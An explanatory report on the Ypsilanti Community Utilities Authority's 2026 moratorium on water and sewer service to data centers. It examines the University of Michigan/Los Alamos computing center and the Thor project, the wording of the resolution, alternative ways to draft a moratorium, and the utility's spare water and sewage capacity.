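# The Ypsilanti utility's 12-month ban on water and sewer service to data centers

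## The utility, the township and the two data center projects

The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA) is the public body that sells water and treats sewage in and around Ypsilanti, Michigan. On April 22, 2026, it barred new water and sewer service to data centers and similar facilities for 12 months. The Charter Township of Ypsilanti had asked for the ban a week earlier. YCUA planned to spend the year studying the facilities' effects, according to WEMU's *YCUA Board of Commissioners approves data center moratorium* (2026), a local radio report.

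Ypsilanti Township is a local government separate from the City of Ypsilanti, a few miles from Ann Arbor. Its officials wanted to stop a $1.25 billion computing center that the University of Michigan plans to build there with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. A township would normally use zoning to block an unwanted building, but the university is exempt from township zoning and property tax, according to the township's *Data Center Information* page. The computing center still needs water, however, and the township appoints three of the utility's five commissioners.

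A moratorium is a temporary halt on approvals while a public body gathers facts or writes rules. Michigan communities often used moratoriums when a new kind of land use arrived, such as wind turbines in the early 2000s, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026). The time limit matters because, under the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, a local government may not ban a land use outright if it has land for that use and there is a "demonstrated need" for it. The City of Ypsilanti adopted a 365-day moratorium on data centers on March 3, 2026. YCUA has no authority over land use, so its own pause instead stops new water and sewer commitments to these projects while the studies go on, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

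### What YCUA is and whom it serves

The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA) grew out of plans for regional sewage treatment. In the late 1960s officials in Wayne County, to the east, proposed a treatment scheme for the Huron River watershed called "SuperSewer". By 1972 officials in Washtenaw County, which includes Ypsilanti, feared that it would never be built, so they proposed their own regional plant at Ypsilanti, which could get 75% federal funding. The township almost completely surrounds the city, so one system made more sense than two, and they merged their water and sewer departments in 1974, according to a history on YCUA's website.

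The legal basis is a state law, Act 233 of 1955, which allows two or more municipalities to incorporate a joint authority that owns and runs water and sewage systems (Michigan Legislature, *Municipal Sewage and Water Supply Systems*, 1955). The authority is a separate legal body that can sue and be sued, issue bonds and sign contracts of up to 40 years to serve other communities, which it may charge more than it charges its founders. It cannot levy taxes. The founders' articles of incorporation determine how the governing board is chosen. On YCUA's board, the city has two representatives and the township has three, according to an audit report by the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority.

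Michael Bodary, the chair, and Jon Ichesco hold the city's seats, according to the City of Ypsilanti's *Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority* page. The other three commissioners are Gloria Peterson, David Ostrowski and Brenda Stumbo. Stumbo is also the township's supervisor, and Peterson is one of its trustees, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. So two members of the township government that requested the ban also sat on the board that considered the request. Stumbo's term on the board began in December 2025, according to the packet for the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's *Board of Commissioners Meeting* (2026). Bodary and Peterson also have ties to the other side, as both retired from jobs at the University of Michigan, according to their biographies on the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's *Agendas & Minutes I Meeting Schedule* page.

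The utility does two jobs, and they cover different territories.

YCUA's first service is selling drinking water, all of which it buys. The township once drew its water from deep wells, and the city from wells and the Huron River. Both moved to Detroit's water system in the 1990s, the city partly because contamination had reached its well field. Since 2016, YCUA has bought its water from the Great Lakes Water Authority, a regional body that supplies about 4 million people. YCUA distributes the water to about 120,000 people. It maintains the mains, pumps and storage tanks in the city and the township, and also supplies Augusta, Pittsfield and Superior townships and parts of York, Canton and Van Buren townships.

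YCUA also treats sewage at its own plant, for a much larger area than it supplies with water. It takes sewage from every community that buys its water, as well as from Sumpter Township and the Western Townships Utilities Authority, which collects from Canton, Plymouth and Northville townships in Wayne County. Salem Township has a contract but was not yet sending any flow when the city compiled its list. Counting Salem, the list has 12 municipalities. Bridge Michigan's *In Ypsilanti, battle lines draw over data centers and sewage* gives the same number and puts the population served at about 330,000.

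The plant opened in 1982 with a capacity of 28.9 million gallons per day (mgd). In 1988 the western townships secured the right to send up to 8.7 mgd and the right to have the plant expanded later, which they exercised in 2000. The state has since approved a rating of 51.2 mgd, measured as average daily flow over a year. A board deciding whether it can take on a large customer therefore needs to know how much water YCUA can buy and pump, and how much room for sewage remains in one plant, part of which YCUA has already promised to townships in the next county.

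### Why data centers need water and sewers

A data center is a building full of servers, which turn the electricity they use into heat. Operators have to remove that heat around the clock or the servers fail. One common method is evaporative cooling, in which water absorbs heat as it evaporates and carries it into the air, as sweat does. The operator must keep replacing the water that evaporates.

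Evaporative cooling also creates a need for sewer service. Pure water leaves as vapor while the dissolved minerals stay behind. If three quarters of the water evaporates, the remaining quarter holds four times the original concentration of minerals. Operators drain some of this water, called blowdown, before the minerals coat or corrode the equipment, and they usually send it to the municipal sewer. Along with the draft resolution, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority gave its commissioners *Cooling the Cloud*, an October 2025 paper from the American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities. The paper describes the discharge as high in sodium, chloride and other dissolved solids, and sometimes warm. Recycling water inside the building reduces how much an operator has to buy but often makes the remaining discharge saltier.

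Closed-loop cooling avoids most of this by recirculating the same liquid, so a facility uses little or no water from day to day. The choice often involves a trade-off, since some designs that save electricity use more water. According to one study the association cites, water use for the same amount of computing can vary by a factor of 10,000, depending on the cooling system, the climate, the efficiency of the servers and the source of the electricity. A utility can therefore tell very little about how much water an applicant will need from the fact that the project is a data center.

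The water also does not have to be drinkable. Data centers can use treated wastewater, a river or their own wells, but by some accounts as much as 57% of the water they consume for cooling has come from drinking-water supplies. Developers in Michigan have another reason to approach a public utility, because a large data center must connect to a municipal water system to qualify for the state's 6% tax break on construction and equipment, Bridge Michigan reported.

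### The computing center

Inside Climate News' *Los Alamos and University of Michigan Want to Build a National Security*, from late 2025, reports that the university and Los Alamos propose two buildings, one for the laboratory's classified federal research and one for the university's work on artificial intelligence. It gives the size as 300,000 square feet, while 404 Media's later *Township fights nuclear weapons data center by passing a moratorium* gives it as 220,000.

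The center would draw about 50 megawatts of electricity when it opens and about 100 several years later. Planet Detroit reported that at an open house in January 2026 the project's leader, the engineering professor Steven Ceccio, gave the maximum as 110 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 80,000 homes. A commercial data center planned for nearby Saline Township would need 1,400 megawatts. But by some estimates, the rest of Ypsilanti Township, which has about 55,000 residents, uses 100 megawatts.

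The university objects to the term "data center" and calls the project a high-performance research computing facility. The project's opponents and several news outlets call it a hyperscale data center. The American Water Works Association uses "hyperscale" for centers typically built for a single company that runs large-scale internet services, which does not describe a research facility shared by a university and a federal laboratory well. The label makes little difference to the ban, because YCUA's resolution also names high-performance computing centers.

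Ceccio made the case for the project in *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, an interview in the university's newspaper, The University Record. Researchers need ever larger computers for work such as drug discovery, cancer treatment and street-level flood modeling. Los Alamos wanted a partner that could provide computing hardware and a supply of scientists, and Michigan won the competition among universities and states. The laboratory will also open a satellite campus in Ann Arbor.

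The university expects the project to employ about 300 people during construction. After that it forecasts 30 to 50 jobs in technical support and more than 200 permanent posts for researchers. Stumbo complains that only about 30 of the jobs would be local. These figures are compatible if most of the researchers work at the Ann Arbor campus.

Ceccio said the university had tried to build the center in Ann Arbor, but its land there lacked adequate access to power lines. Grasso (2026), the university's president, gave a fuller list of requirements in a July letter to Congresswoman Debbie Dingell, which the director of Los Alamos also signed. The site had to be near a main transmission line and a municipal water system with spare capacity, and it needed sewers, data lines and enough land for an electrical substation and buffer zones. Two sites in the township met these requirements, and the township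 had already zoned both for light industry. The university had originally chosen evaporative cooling because YCUA's water was readily available, and it expected to use up to 500,000 gallons a day. The ban restricted access to that water, which was one of the university's reasons for choosing the township.

One site is near Textile and Bridge roads, on the south bank of the Huron River and close to public parks. The other is at Willow Run, west of the airport, on the contaminated grounds of a former General Motors plant where the American Center for Mobility now operates. Township officials pressed for Willow Run if the project had to be built. Stumbo had visited a data center of similar size in Ohio and left thinking, "Holy cow this is heavy industrial use." A residents' group, Stop the Data Center, opposed both sites and objected that the Willow Run center would be beside West Willow, a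 neighborhood with a high score on the state's environmental justice screen. The university was still deciding between the sites when YCUA voted. It chose Textile Road in August 2026, and its regents approved the project in November.

The university had already been buying land at Textile Road, paying $1.5 million for 20 acres in 2024. In March 2026 it closed on another 124 acres, formerly owned by a railroad, for $5.2 million, bringing its holding to about 144 acres. The township's attorney, Doug Winters, accuses the university of winning a state incentive with a modest plan in late 2024 and then scaling it up dramatically. Grasso denies that the project grew. He says the electricity company DTE had chosen a separate six-acre parcel for the substation, that parcel proved unsuitable in early 2025, and the regents approved the larger purchase that June to make room for the electrical equipment.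 That explains why the university looked for more land, but barely addresses the township's complaint that it learned about the plans late and in pieces.

Much of the opposition concerns nuclear weapons. Ceccio described the laboratory's defense work as stewardship, which means using computers to check, without test explosions, that existing warheads remain safe and reliable. The nuclear weapons program would process "secret restricted data" on one of the center's two computers, said Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, and the laboratory confirmed that its research would include simulations related to plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, according to Planet Detroit's summary of a report in *The Michigan Daily*.

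The July letter rules out producing or storing weapons or nuclear materials at the site, but it acknowledges that the research could serve the laboratory's mission of providing "nuclear deterrence options for the U.S. military". Los Alamos would use the center for weapons research but would not make weapons there. On March 31, 2026, two weeks before they asked YCUA for the ban, the township's trustees passed a resolution against a Los Alamos nuclear research facility anywhere in the township. That objection does not concern pipes or treatment capacity, the subjects a water utility has expertise in.

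### The Thor project

The ban also covers a second, commercial project. The developer Thor Equities has proposed a data center costing about $1 billion on 822 acres in Augusta Township, a small farming community southeast of Ann Arbor, near the city of Milan. The data center could use 3 million gallons of water a day, six times the university's figure.

Residents organized against the Thor project. Thor is a private company with no exemption from local zoning, so its opponents could fight the rezoning of the land, which went to a ballot question in August 2026. The university's opponents did not have that option. Augusta Township buys its water from YCUA and sends its sewage there, but it did not found the utility and appoints none of its commissioners. The board that suspended service to the Thor project answers to two other communities, and it acted on a request from one of them about a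 different building.

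## How the township obtained the ban and what it forbids

Zoning could not stop the computing center, so Ypsilanti Township went to its water utility, which controls services the project needs. Within five weeks of learning that the university had finished buying the Textile Road land, the township had persuaded the utility to ban water and sewer service to data centers for 12 months.

### Why zoning could not stop the university

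Each of Michigan's 15 public universities can buy land anywhere in the state and decide what to build on it without the local government's approval, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Revisits University Land Rights Over UM Data Center*, a reprint of a March 2026 Detroit News article. The state constitution gives them this exemption by making them self-governing and protecting them from state intervention.

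The constitution does not say how universities and local governments should deal with each other, and Eric Lupher, president of the nonprofit Citizens Research Council of Michigan, disputes that the exemption has to be as broad as it is. He argues that the independence mainly concerns education, such as which majors a university offers and how students earn credits. Universities already obey state laws on food safety, employment and discrimination, so Lupher sees no reason the state could not also regulate how they use land. That would require the legislature to act, so his argument did not help the township in the spring of 2026.

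The township's zoning did not apply to the data center. If it had, the township could have objected to the project, because township officials said in January that the light-industrial zoning at Textile Road did not cover a data center's industrial needs. An ordinary developer would have had to settle that question with the township before building. Stumbo, the township supervisor, wants universities to go through "the same process as any other developer".

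Three Democratic state representatives, Jimmie Wilson Jr. of Ypsilanti and Jason Morgan and Morgan Foreman of Ann Arbor, tried to change the rule in June 2026. In a Michigan House Democrats press release, *Ann Arbor, Ypsilanti Lawmakers Introduce Legislation to End University of Michigan's Unilateral* (2026), they complained that the University of Michigan had bought more than 300 acres in two years. The purchases included Concordia University's 140-acre Ann Arbor campus, for which Michigan agreed to pay $60 million, according to the Ann Arbor Observer's *Seeking a Check on U-M's Expansion*.

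The package has three parts. House Joint Resolution X would amend the constitution to make the university's regents comply with local ordinances and zoning. House Bill 6120 would amend the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, and House Bill 6121 would amend an 1851 law on the university, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Legislation Introduced June 23–25, 2026* (2026). The constitutional amendment is the hardest part to pass because it needs a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate, then approval in a statewide vote. It is also the most important part because, if the exemption does come from the constitution, the university could argue that an ordinary law cannot remove it.

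None of this would help the township with the computing center, because the legislation covers only property the university acquires after January 1, 2027, according to MLive's *Lawmakers aim to force University of Michigan to follow local zoning rules* (2026). The university bought the Textile Road land in 2024 and 2026. Wilson also introduced a bill in December 2025 to withhold $100 million in state money for the site. In March, a bipartisan group of representatives proposed a one-year halt to all data center construction in Michigan. Government Technology noted that the halt would probably not affect the computing center, because construction was not due to start until late 2027 or 2028. The construction timetable also matters for the utility's ban, which began with a one-year term too.

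### Why water service was still in local hands

The exemption lets the university decide what to build on its own land, but the university still needed YCUA for water and sewer service. The township and the city appoint YCUA's board. The township had no similar influence over electricity, which comes from the power company DTE. In August 2026, the township tried to gain some with a six-month moratorium on large electric utility structures, according to WXYZ's *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures*.

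A water utility has narrower powers than a zoning board, which can consider noise, light, traffic and how neighboring land is used. The utility deals with supply, treatment and cost, and it also has duties to the people who ask it for service. The township therefore had to recast its objection to a nuclear weapons laboratory as a question about water and sewage.

The township acted in two resolutions, two weeks apart. In August 2025, rather than oppose the project outright, its trustees had asked the university to move it from the river to a site near the West Willow neighborhood. On March 18, 2026, Chris Kolb, a university vice president, texted Stumbo that the university had closed on the 124 acres at Textile Road, according to the township. On March 31 the trustees held a special meeting, heard 19 public comments and passed Resolution 2026-05, which opposes a Los Alamos nuclear research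 facility anywhere in the township. The vote was unanimous, with one trustee absent.

Resolution 2026-05 is about weapons and war. It calls the facility a "Tier 1" high-value target for terrorists and foreign adversaries and warns that the project could turn the township from a civilian community into "a potential target zone", Planet Detroit reported. The resolution had no legal force against the facility's owner, which did not need the township's permission.

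At another special meeting on April 15, the trustees unanimously passed Resolution 2026-08, which asks YCUA for a 12-month pause on utility service to data centers and a set of studies. The resolution raises the risks of large volumes of wastewater, chemical pollution and warm discharge, and states that the township has too little evidence that YCUA could serve data centers without affecting its other customers. Finch (2026), in *Ypsilanti Township Seeks Utility Pause for Data Centers*, describes this as a shift from broad opposition to a more targeted strategy.

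Doug Winters, the township's attorney, told the meeting that "sewer capacity is really finite" and that whatever a data center uses is unavailable to new homes and businesses. Of the arguments made, this one best fits a utility's job. Residents who spoke that evening worried about water and pollution too. They also raised noise, light, property values and the enjoyment of their homes, most of which YCUA has no say over. Winters said that further resolutions on noise and power use would follow.

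He also said that the resolution was not focused on any particular data center. Its wording singled out no project, and there was a second large one in the utility's territory, but few people can have doubted that the U-M/Los Alamos project had prompted it. Stumbo urged speed because "time is of the essence". The local radio station's report, *Ypsilanti Township asks for YCUA's help to slow down U-M/Los Alamos project* (Meerschaert, 2026), presented slowing that project as the purpose of the request.

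### The utility's vote

Luther Blackburn, YCUA's executive director, recommended the ban in a letter dated April 16, the day after the township's meeting. His memo to the commissioners describes the township's resolution as similar "in all material aspects" to the one he was proposing. Neither the memo nor the resolution includes an estimate of how much water or sewer capacity YCUA had to spare. This was a weak way to prepare the decision. A utility that receives such a request from one of its founders should add its own capacity figures before voting, because the township does not have them.

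On the eve of the vote, Blackburn said YCUA had to learn how much strain data centers could put on it, and that the situation had been "evolving and fluid" for a year or more (Meerschaert, 2026, *YCUA Commissioners to vote on data center moratorium*). The same day, the university sent YCUA a letter threatening legal action if the ban passed.

The commissioners met at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, April 22. About 10 residents and city council member Me'Chelle King spoke in favor of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*. Leah Mills-Chapman, who lives in West Willow, said the ban would advance racial and environmental justice in an area that already suffers from foul odors and pollution. The township had tried to steer the project toward her neighborhood the previous August. Wendy Albers came from Augusta Township, whose board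 had approved rezoning for the Thor project over strong local opposition. "There's no one really protecting us," she said. The pause could give communities time to do their own research.

Mills-Chapman and Albers had different grievances, neither mainly about YCUA's capacity. But Stumbo, speaking as a commissioner, said that "two large data centers could take our capacity just like that," and that there might then be none left for new homes or for businesses that would create jobs.

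The vote was unanimous, but Jon Ichesco, the board's secretary and treasurer and holder of one of the city's two seats, told WEMU he had been a bit hesitant. He thought YCUA could probably finish the studies in 12 months but saw "no guarantee" of it, and he wanted to limit litigation costs. He added, "We also represent more than Ypsi and Ypsi Township."

YCUA cannot levy taxes, so if it has to defend the ban in court, its customers will pay most of the cost. Many of them live in communities that did not ask for the ban and have no seat on the board.

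Stumbo and Peterson were in a different position because they were members of both boards. The founders of a joint utility appoint commissioners to represent their interests, so some overlap is normal, but it leaves the decision open to the charge that the township was granting its own request. The unanimous vote helps YCUA answer that charge because at least one of the city's commissioners agreed despite his doubts, though a record of the board questioning the request would have helped more.

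The Ypsilanti City Council formally backed the ban afterwards, in a unanimous vote on May 19. Council member Amber Fellows had urged the council to support it and had asked YCUA to have the resolution drafted, according to *Ypsilanti City Council votes in support of YCUA data center moratorium* (MacDonald, 2026). The council made one change to the draft, which had stated as a finding that the state's tax incentives for data centers hurt local tax revenues. The version that passed commits the city to explore how the incentives affect those revenues, "if at all".

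YCUA's resolution went further than the city council was willing to go. In it, YCUA found that the incentives have an "irreparable and harmful impact upon tax revenues" for local governments and schools. YCUA also stated, in the eighth clause, that both the township and the city support the resolution. On April 22 the city had its own zoning moratorium in place, but its council did not vote to support the utility's ban until almost four weeks later.

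### What Resolution 26-08 covers

The text the board voted on is in the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's packet for the April 22 meeting. It opens with "whereas" paragraphs, called recitals, that give the reasons for the decision, followed by nine numbered clauses that state what the board has decided.

The recitals rely heavily on *Cooling the Cloud*, the American Water Works Association paper. They also criticize state tax policy at length for creating "artificially-induced market demand" and for pressing utilities to commit capacity before they can study it. According to one recital, data center representatives continue to ask YCUA about its capacity, which shows that the utility faced a general problem as well as a dispute with the university.

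Some of the reasoning in the recitals is careless. One recital states that the four kinds of facility "may consume up to 5 million gallons of water per day". The association's paper gives that figure as a reported maximum for some large data centers, and it is 10 times what the university expected to use. The same recital claims that the facilities will need wastewater treatment for each gallon, but water that evaporates never reaches the sewer. If three quarters of the supply evaporates, 5 million gallons produces only 1.25 million gallons of sewage.

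YCUA seems to have miscopied another recital from the township's resolution. The township's version cites insufficient evidence that YCUA can serve data centers. In YCUA's version, the utility itself "needs to demonstrate" that its infrastructure can meet the demand, and the sentence then becomes ungrammatical. Taken literally, this makes YCUA responsible for proving that it can serve data centers, even as it refuses them service.

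Clause 1 imposes the ban. It covers four kinds of facility:

- hyperscale data centers
- mid-sized data centers
- artificial intelligence computing facilities
- high-performance computational centers

The resolution does not define the types of facility it covers, and it sets no minimum floor area, electrical load or volume of water. It names hyperscale and mid-sized data centers, which implies that small ones can still connect, but it does not specify where "mid-sized" begins. The other two categories have no size limits. A hospital that wanted a new building with a room of servers for analyzing scans could not tell whether the building would count as an artificial intelligence computing facility.

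The fourth category is close to the university's name for its project, so the university cannot avoid the ban by arguing that the computing center is not a data center.

### What YCUA may not do

Clause 1 forbids the "delivery, commitment, reservation, extension, or approval" of water and sewer service to these facilities. Clause 2 gives a non-exhaustive list of examples. YCUA may not make new service connections, reserve capacity, commit to expanding its infrastructure, or give preliminary or conditional approvals.

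Clause 5 repeats part of this as a promise about YCUA's own conduct during "the 12-month moratorium period". The utility will not sign capacity reservation agreements, which set aside part of its capacity for a future customer. It will not issue will-serve letters, which state that it will supply a development and which builders and lenders often need before construction. It also will not give conditional approvals or make infrastructure commitments "that could prejudice the outcome" of the studies. Under that wording, an applicant could argue that some commitments are allowed because they would not prejudice anything, such as an agreement to pay for a new main if YCUA later approves service. That argument would probably fail, because clause 1 is broader and forbids any commitment of service.

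Clause 3 requires YCUA to complete six analyses, on subjects from long-term water supply to emergency response. Clause 4 requires a public process, outside experts where appropriate, peer review and quarterly progress reports. The reports go to the public and to the governing bodies of the "Local Units", which the resolution defines as the township and the city. The resolution does not require a separate report to Augusta Township, where Thor wants to build.

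Clauses 6 to 8 restate the justification. Clause 9 requires copies to be sent to the governor, both US senators, Congresswoman Dingell, two state legislators and the county commissioners. A utility would have little need to notify so many politicians about a routine capacity study, so the clause suggests that the ban was also a public protest.

### What it leaves alone

The ban applies only to YCUA's service. The university and Thor may still buy land, design buildings, apply for permits and arrange electricity. They may also look for water elsewhere, such as from their own wells. The text does not forbid YCUA from talking to them, answering their questions or receiving their plans.

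The ban does not affect other customers, however much water they want. A food factory that needed 500,000 gallons a day could apply for service in the usual way, but the university could not apply for a data center with the same demand.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to existing data centers. The Sun Times News understood it as a pause on new commitments, which is the natural reading of clause 2. But clause 1 also forbids "delivery", and the resolution has no exception for facilities that already receive water. By contrast, the moratorium in Mattoon, Illinois, lets existing businesses that may meet the definition of a data center continue as before, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

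The resolution also has no procedure for exceptions, even for an applicant who could show that its building would use no more water than a house.

### When it ends

Most reports describe the ban as lasting 12 months, but the resolution is less clear about when it ends. Clause 1 sets a term of "not less than 12 months". Clause 3 keeps the ban in force until YCUA completes the studies. Clause 5 refers to "the 12-month moratorium period", as if the length were fixed.

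The most natural reading is that the ban ends after 12 months or when the studies are complete, whichever comes later. If YCUA finishes the studies in December 2026, the ban continues until April 22, 2027, under clause 1. If it finishes in October 2027, clauses 1 and 3 bar service until then, even though clause 5 will have expired, so the ban lasts about 18 months.

Even the second of those events is not clearly defined. The list of studies in clause 3 is open-ended, so the board could add to it. The text does not state who decides that a study is complete, whether completion includes the peer review, or whether the board must vote to lift the ban.

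### Covering a type of building or setting a threshold

YCUA banned types of building. The ban was quick to write, and an applicant cannot easily avoid it by changing the design. A developer would gain nothing by promising low water use and later asking for more. The commissioners also did not have to set a numerical limit, which would have been difficult without a current study of the utility's capacity.

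Water use varies so widely between data centers that the type of building is a poor guide to its effect on the system. The association's paper, on which the resolution depends, recommends site-specific analysis for planning decisions. Yet the ban would deny a connection even to a center that needed very little water. The university objected in its letter that the ban singles out data centers "by label rather than by utility impact", according to 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'*.

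Other governments have limited their moratoriums to data centers above a certain size. Mattoon's applies to those larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre. The computing center would be at least 10 times that size. Proposals in several states set the threshold by electrical load instead. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud More Moratoriums on Data Centers* (2026) lists thresholds of 100 megawatts in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, 50 in South Dakota, 20 in New York, 5 in South Carolina and 1 in Virginia. New York's governor then set that state's threshold at 50 megawatts in a July executive order, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*.

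The computing center could open without restriction under a 100-megawatt threshold. Its opening load would equal a 50-megawatt threshold, and the university could stay below that by installing slightly less equipment at first. A developer can also stay below a threshold by splitting a project into phases or among separate companies, so the rule needs to count the whole site at its planned full size.

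Gallons are a better measure for a water utility than floor area or megawatts. YCUA could have suspended approvals for any new customer whose demand would exceed, say, 250,000 gallons on its busiest day, with a second limit for sewage. Such a rule would have covered the university's original plan for 500,000 gallons a day. Unlike the actual ban, it would also have given the university a reason to redesign its cooling, because a project below the limit would no longer be a problem for the utility.

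A volume threshold also has weaknesses. The estimates come from the applicant, so the utility needs a way to enforce them, such as a cap in the service agreement. A limit on volume alone would miss a small but very salty flow of blowdown. A rule that treats all customers alike would be fairer, but it might also stop a factory that the township would welcome. It would therefore have been harder to win support from officials who wanted to keep room for other development.

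YCUA chose a ban based on the type of facility, which fits the township's aims more closely than the utility's own. Such a ban works better for a community that mainly wants to stop a particular building, because engineers cannot design around it. A threshold would be better for a utility that mainly wants to protect its capacity.

### Barring connections or also promises

A ban on physical connections alone would have had almost no effect, because the university did not plan to start construction until late 2027 or 2028, well after the 12 months were due to end.

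At an early stage, a developer needs a promise of service. Once a utility has reserved capacity or issued a will-serve letter, the developer can spend money relying on it, and a study that later finds too little capacity comes too late to help. The resolution bars reservations, letters and conditional approvals, which keeps the decision open until the results arrive. This is the best-drafted part of the resolution, and it ties the ban directly to the studies that justify it.

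The ban could fail if an applicant with enough money, or enough confidence of winning in court, starts building without the letter and presents the utility with a half-finished building. It may also leave YCUA with less information. Its engineers need detailed figures for peak demand, cooling design and discharge chemistry to model a data center's effect, and an applicant who cannot get even conditional approval has less reason to provide them. To keep the ban's protection and still get this data, the board could add a clause allowing applications and technical review to continue, while stating that neither creates any right to service.

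### A fixed term or an end tied to the studies

With a fixed term, everyone knows when the restriction will end. The deadline also puts pressure on the utility to finish its research, and the ban is easier to defend as temporary. In Michigan, the length of a moratorium has to meet a legal standard of "reasonableness" that takes account of the time and research involved, according to Michigan Public. But the ban could expire before the board knows what it can supply. The applicant would then get its hearing without that information, which is the situation the ban was supposed to prevent.

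Ichesco had reason to worry about this, because on the day of the vote YCUA had not hired anyone to do the work. Blackburn said that the utility would first decide which studies it needed and then invite experts to bid for them, so preparation would take up part of the 12 months.

Tying the ban's end to the studies removes that danger but creates a worse one, because the utility controls the pace of its own research. It could prolong the ban by working slowly or adding another study. An applicant with a good case that the system has enough capacity might wait indefinitely for a report confirming it, and the longer the wait, the closer it comes to a refusal.

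Fruitland Township, also in Michigan, combined the two methods the other way round. Its moratorium on data center applications lasts six months or until new zoning rules take effect, "whichever occurs first", according to Fruitland Township's *Article XXVIII Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026). If the zoning work runs late, the township's elected board can extend the moratorium only by passing a resolution before it expires. Members have to vote in public, and residents and applicants can ask them why they want to continue it.

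YCUA could adopt the same arrangement by amending three clauses. The amended clauses would set a single end date, end the ban sooner if the board accepts the studies, and require any extension to state its length and list the studies still outstanding.

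## How much water and sewer capacity the data centers would take

When YCUA's commissioners voted for the ban, their papers didn't include an estimate of spare capacity, but the utility's director and the university had both given figures publicly. Based on those figures, the computing center and the Thor project would together use 35% to 44% of YCUA's spare sewage treatment capacity if they returned half the water they bought as sewage. The computing center alone would use 5% to 6%.

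Anyone can redo this calculation with different assumptions about the utility's spare capacity, the amount of water each project would buy and the share of that water that would reach the sewer. The university talked about spare water and the township about spare sewage treatment, so they often seemed to contradict each other when they were discussing different things.

### Spare water and spare sewage treatment

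The university's figure is larger. Steven Ceccio, who leads the project, told The University Record in February 2026 that YCUA had an excess water supply of 8 to 10 million gallons a day, "way more capacity than it can actually sell". He gave no source, but YCUA's director, Luther Blackburn, gave the same range in July 2025, when he said a development would have to use that much water before it strained the system (Meerschaert, *YCUA says proposed U-M data center likely won't strain water system*, 2025).

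Blackburn estimated in April 2026 that the sewage treatment plant had 4 to 5 mgd of excess capacity, according to Planet Detroit, though YCUA's last wastewater master plan dates from 2018. Doug Winters, the township's attorney, told Bridge Michigan that the plant can treat 51 mgd and that YCUA has allocated all but 5 mgd of that.

The water range is exactly double the sewage range, which may be a coincidence. But Blackburn was describing how large a customer the system could take. If he was thinking of sewer capacity and assumed that half the water would return as sewage, his 8 to 10 mgd is the sewage estimate doubled, and is not evidence about water supply. The commissioners should ask for a separate water figure, based on how much the Great Lakes Water Authority will sell and how much YCUA's pumps and mains can carry.

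Winters considers sewer capacity the real limit on development, as Finch reported, and there are good reasons for this view. YCUA can probably buy more water from its regional supplier, but all its sewage goes to one plant, which takes years to enlarge. The western townships requested an expansion in 2000, and YCUA completed it in July 2006, according to YCUA's *Wastewater System* page. New homes return most of their water to the sewer, so a growing town uses up spare water and spare sewage treatment at similar rates. The 4 to 5 mgd of spare sewage treatment would therefore run out well before the 8 to 10 mgd of spare water.

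A data center with evaporative cooling is different because much of its water evaporates instead of returning to the sewer. If half the water returns, the center uses equal shares of YCUA's spare water capacity and spare sewage treatment capacity. If less than half returns, it uses a larger share of the water capacity. Winters is right about what limits the township's growth, but the water supply could be the tighter limit for the data centers.

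### Capacity already promised to other communities

The treatment plant appears to have much more spare capacity than Blackburn estimates. It discharges about 650 million gallons a month, according to YCUA's undated description, or roughly 21 million gallons a day (mgd). The state rates its capacity at 51.2 mgd, which would leave about 30 mgd unused on an average day, six times what Blackburn and Winters call spare.

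The difference is capacity that YCUA has promised to others. The largest share belongs to the Western Townships Utilities Authority (WTUA), which may use up to 54% of the plant, according to YCUA's *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2024). That is 27.6 mgd, which leaves 23.6 mgd for everyone else. WTUA's three townships currently divide their sewage between YCUA and Wayne County. YCUA expected to receive most of it once the townships finished negotiating with the county, so it cannot treat their unused share as available.

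Some other promised capacity may never be needed. Salem Township has not used its sewer contract. Superior Township strongly opposed having the connecting pipe run through it, so Salem decided to seek a state permit for its own small plant, according to Salem Township's *Wastewater Treatment Plant* page. YCUA should find out how much capacity the contract reserves and whether Salem would give it up.

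Existing customers did not seem to be using up the remaining capacity in early 2026. Blackburn told the board in March that water sales were down 1.1% for the year to date and sewer sales 3.7%, according to minutes in the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's April packet. A few months of sales are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the board had time to assess its capacity properly.

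### How much water each project would use

The published figure for the computing center's water use rose from 200,000 gallons a day to 500,000 in seven months. Blackburn gave the first figure in July 2025, when YCUA had seen only plans. He called it "not a substantial amount of water" and said the center would not affect service to residents at all and would probably need no capital improvements. Inside Climate News repeated the figure late that year, attributing it to local utility officials. In February 2026, Ceccio said the center could draw 500,000 gallons a day at its "eventual highest operating level".

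The most likely explanation is that the two men were describing different stages of the project. The center's electricity use would double in the years after it opened. If water use also doubles, 500,000 gallons a day at full size means 250,000 at opening, which is close to Blackburn's figure. But Inside Climate News gave the 200,000 gallons alongside the full-size load of 100 megawatts, which does not fit this explanation. The lower number could instead be a daily average and the higher one a maximum. Ceccio did not mention the earlier figure in his interview. The university has since changed its cooling design, so all of these numbers describe the plan as it stood when YCUA voted.

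The figures for the Thor project are further apart. In August 2025, a local business development official said Thor planned to cool its servers with water from YCUA (The Sun Times News, 2025). Kelly House of Bridge Michigan reported that year that the project would consume more than 1 million gallons a day. Planet Detroit, citing MLive, was still using 1 million gallons a day in April 2026, while Bridge Michigan's report on the ban, published that spring, gave 3 million.

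None of these reports explains the increase. "More than 1 million" is a minimum, so it is technically compatible with 3 million, and early estimates for data centers often change with the design. But the gap of 2 million gallons a day is four times the computing center's demand, so a better estimate from Thor would improve YCUA's forecast far more than any better estimate from the university.

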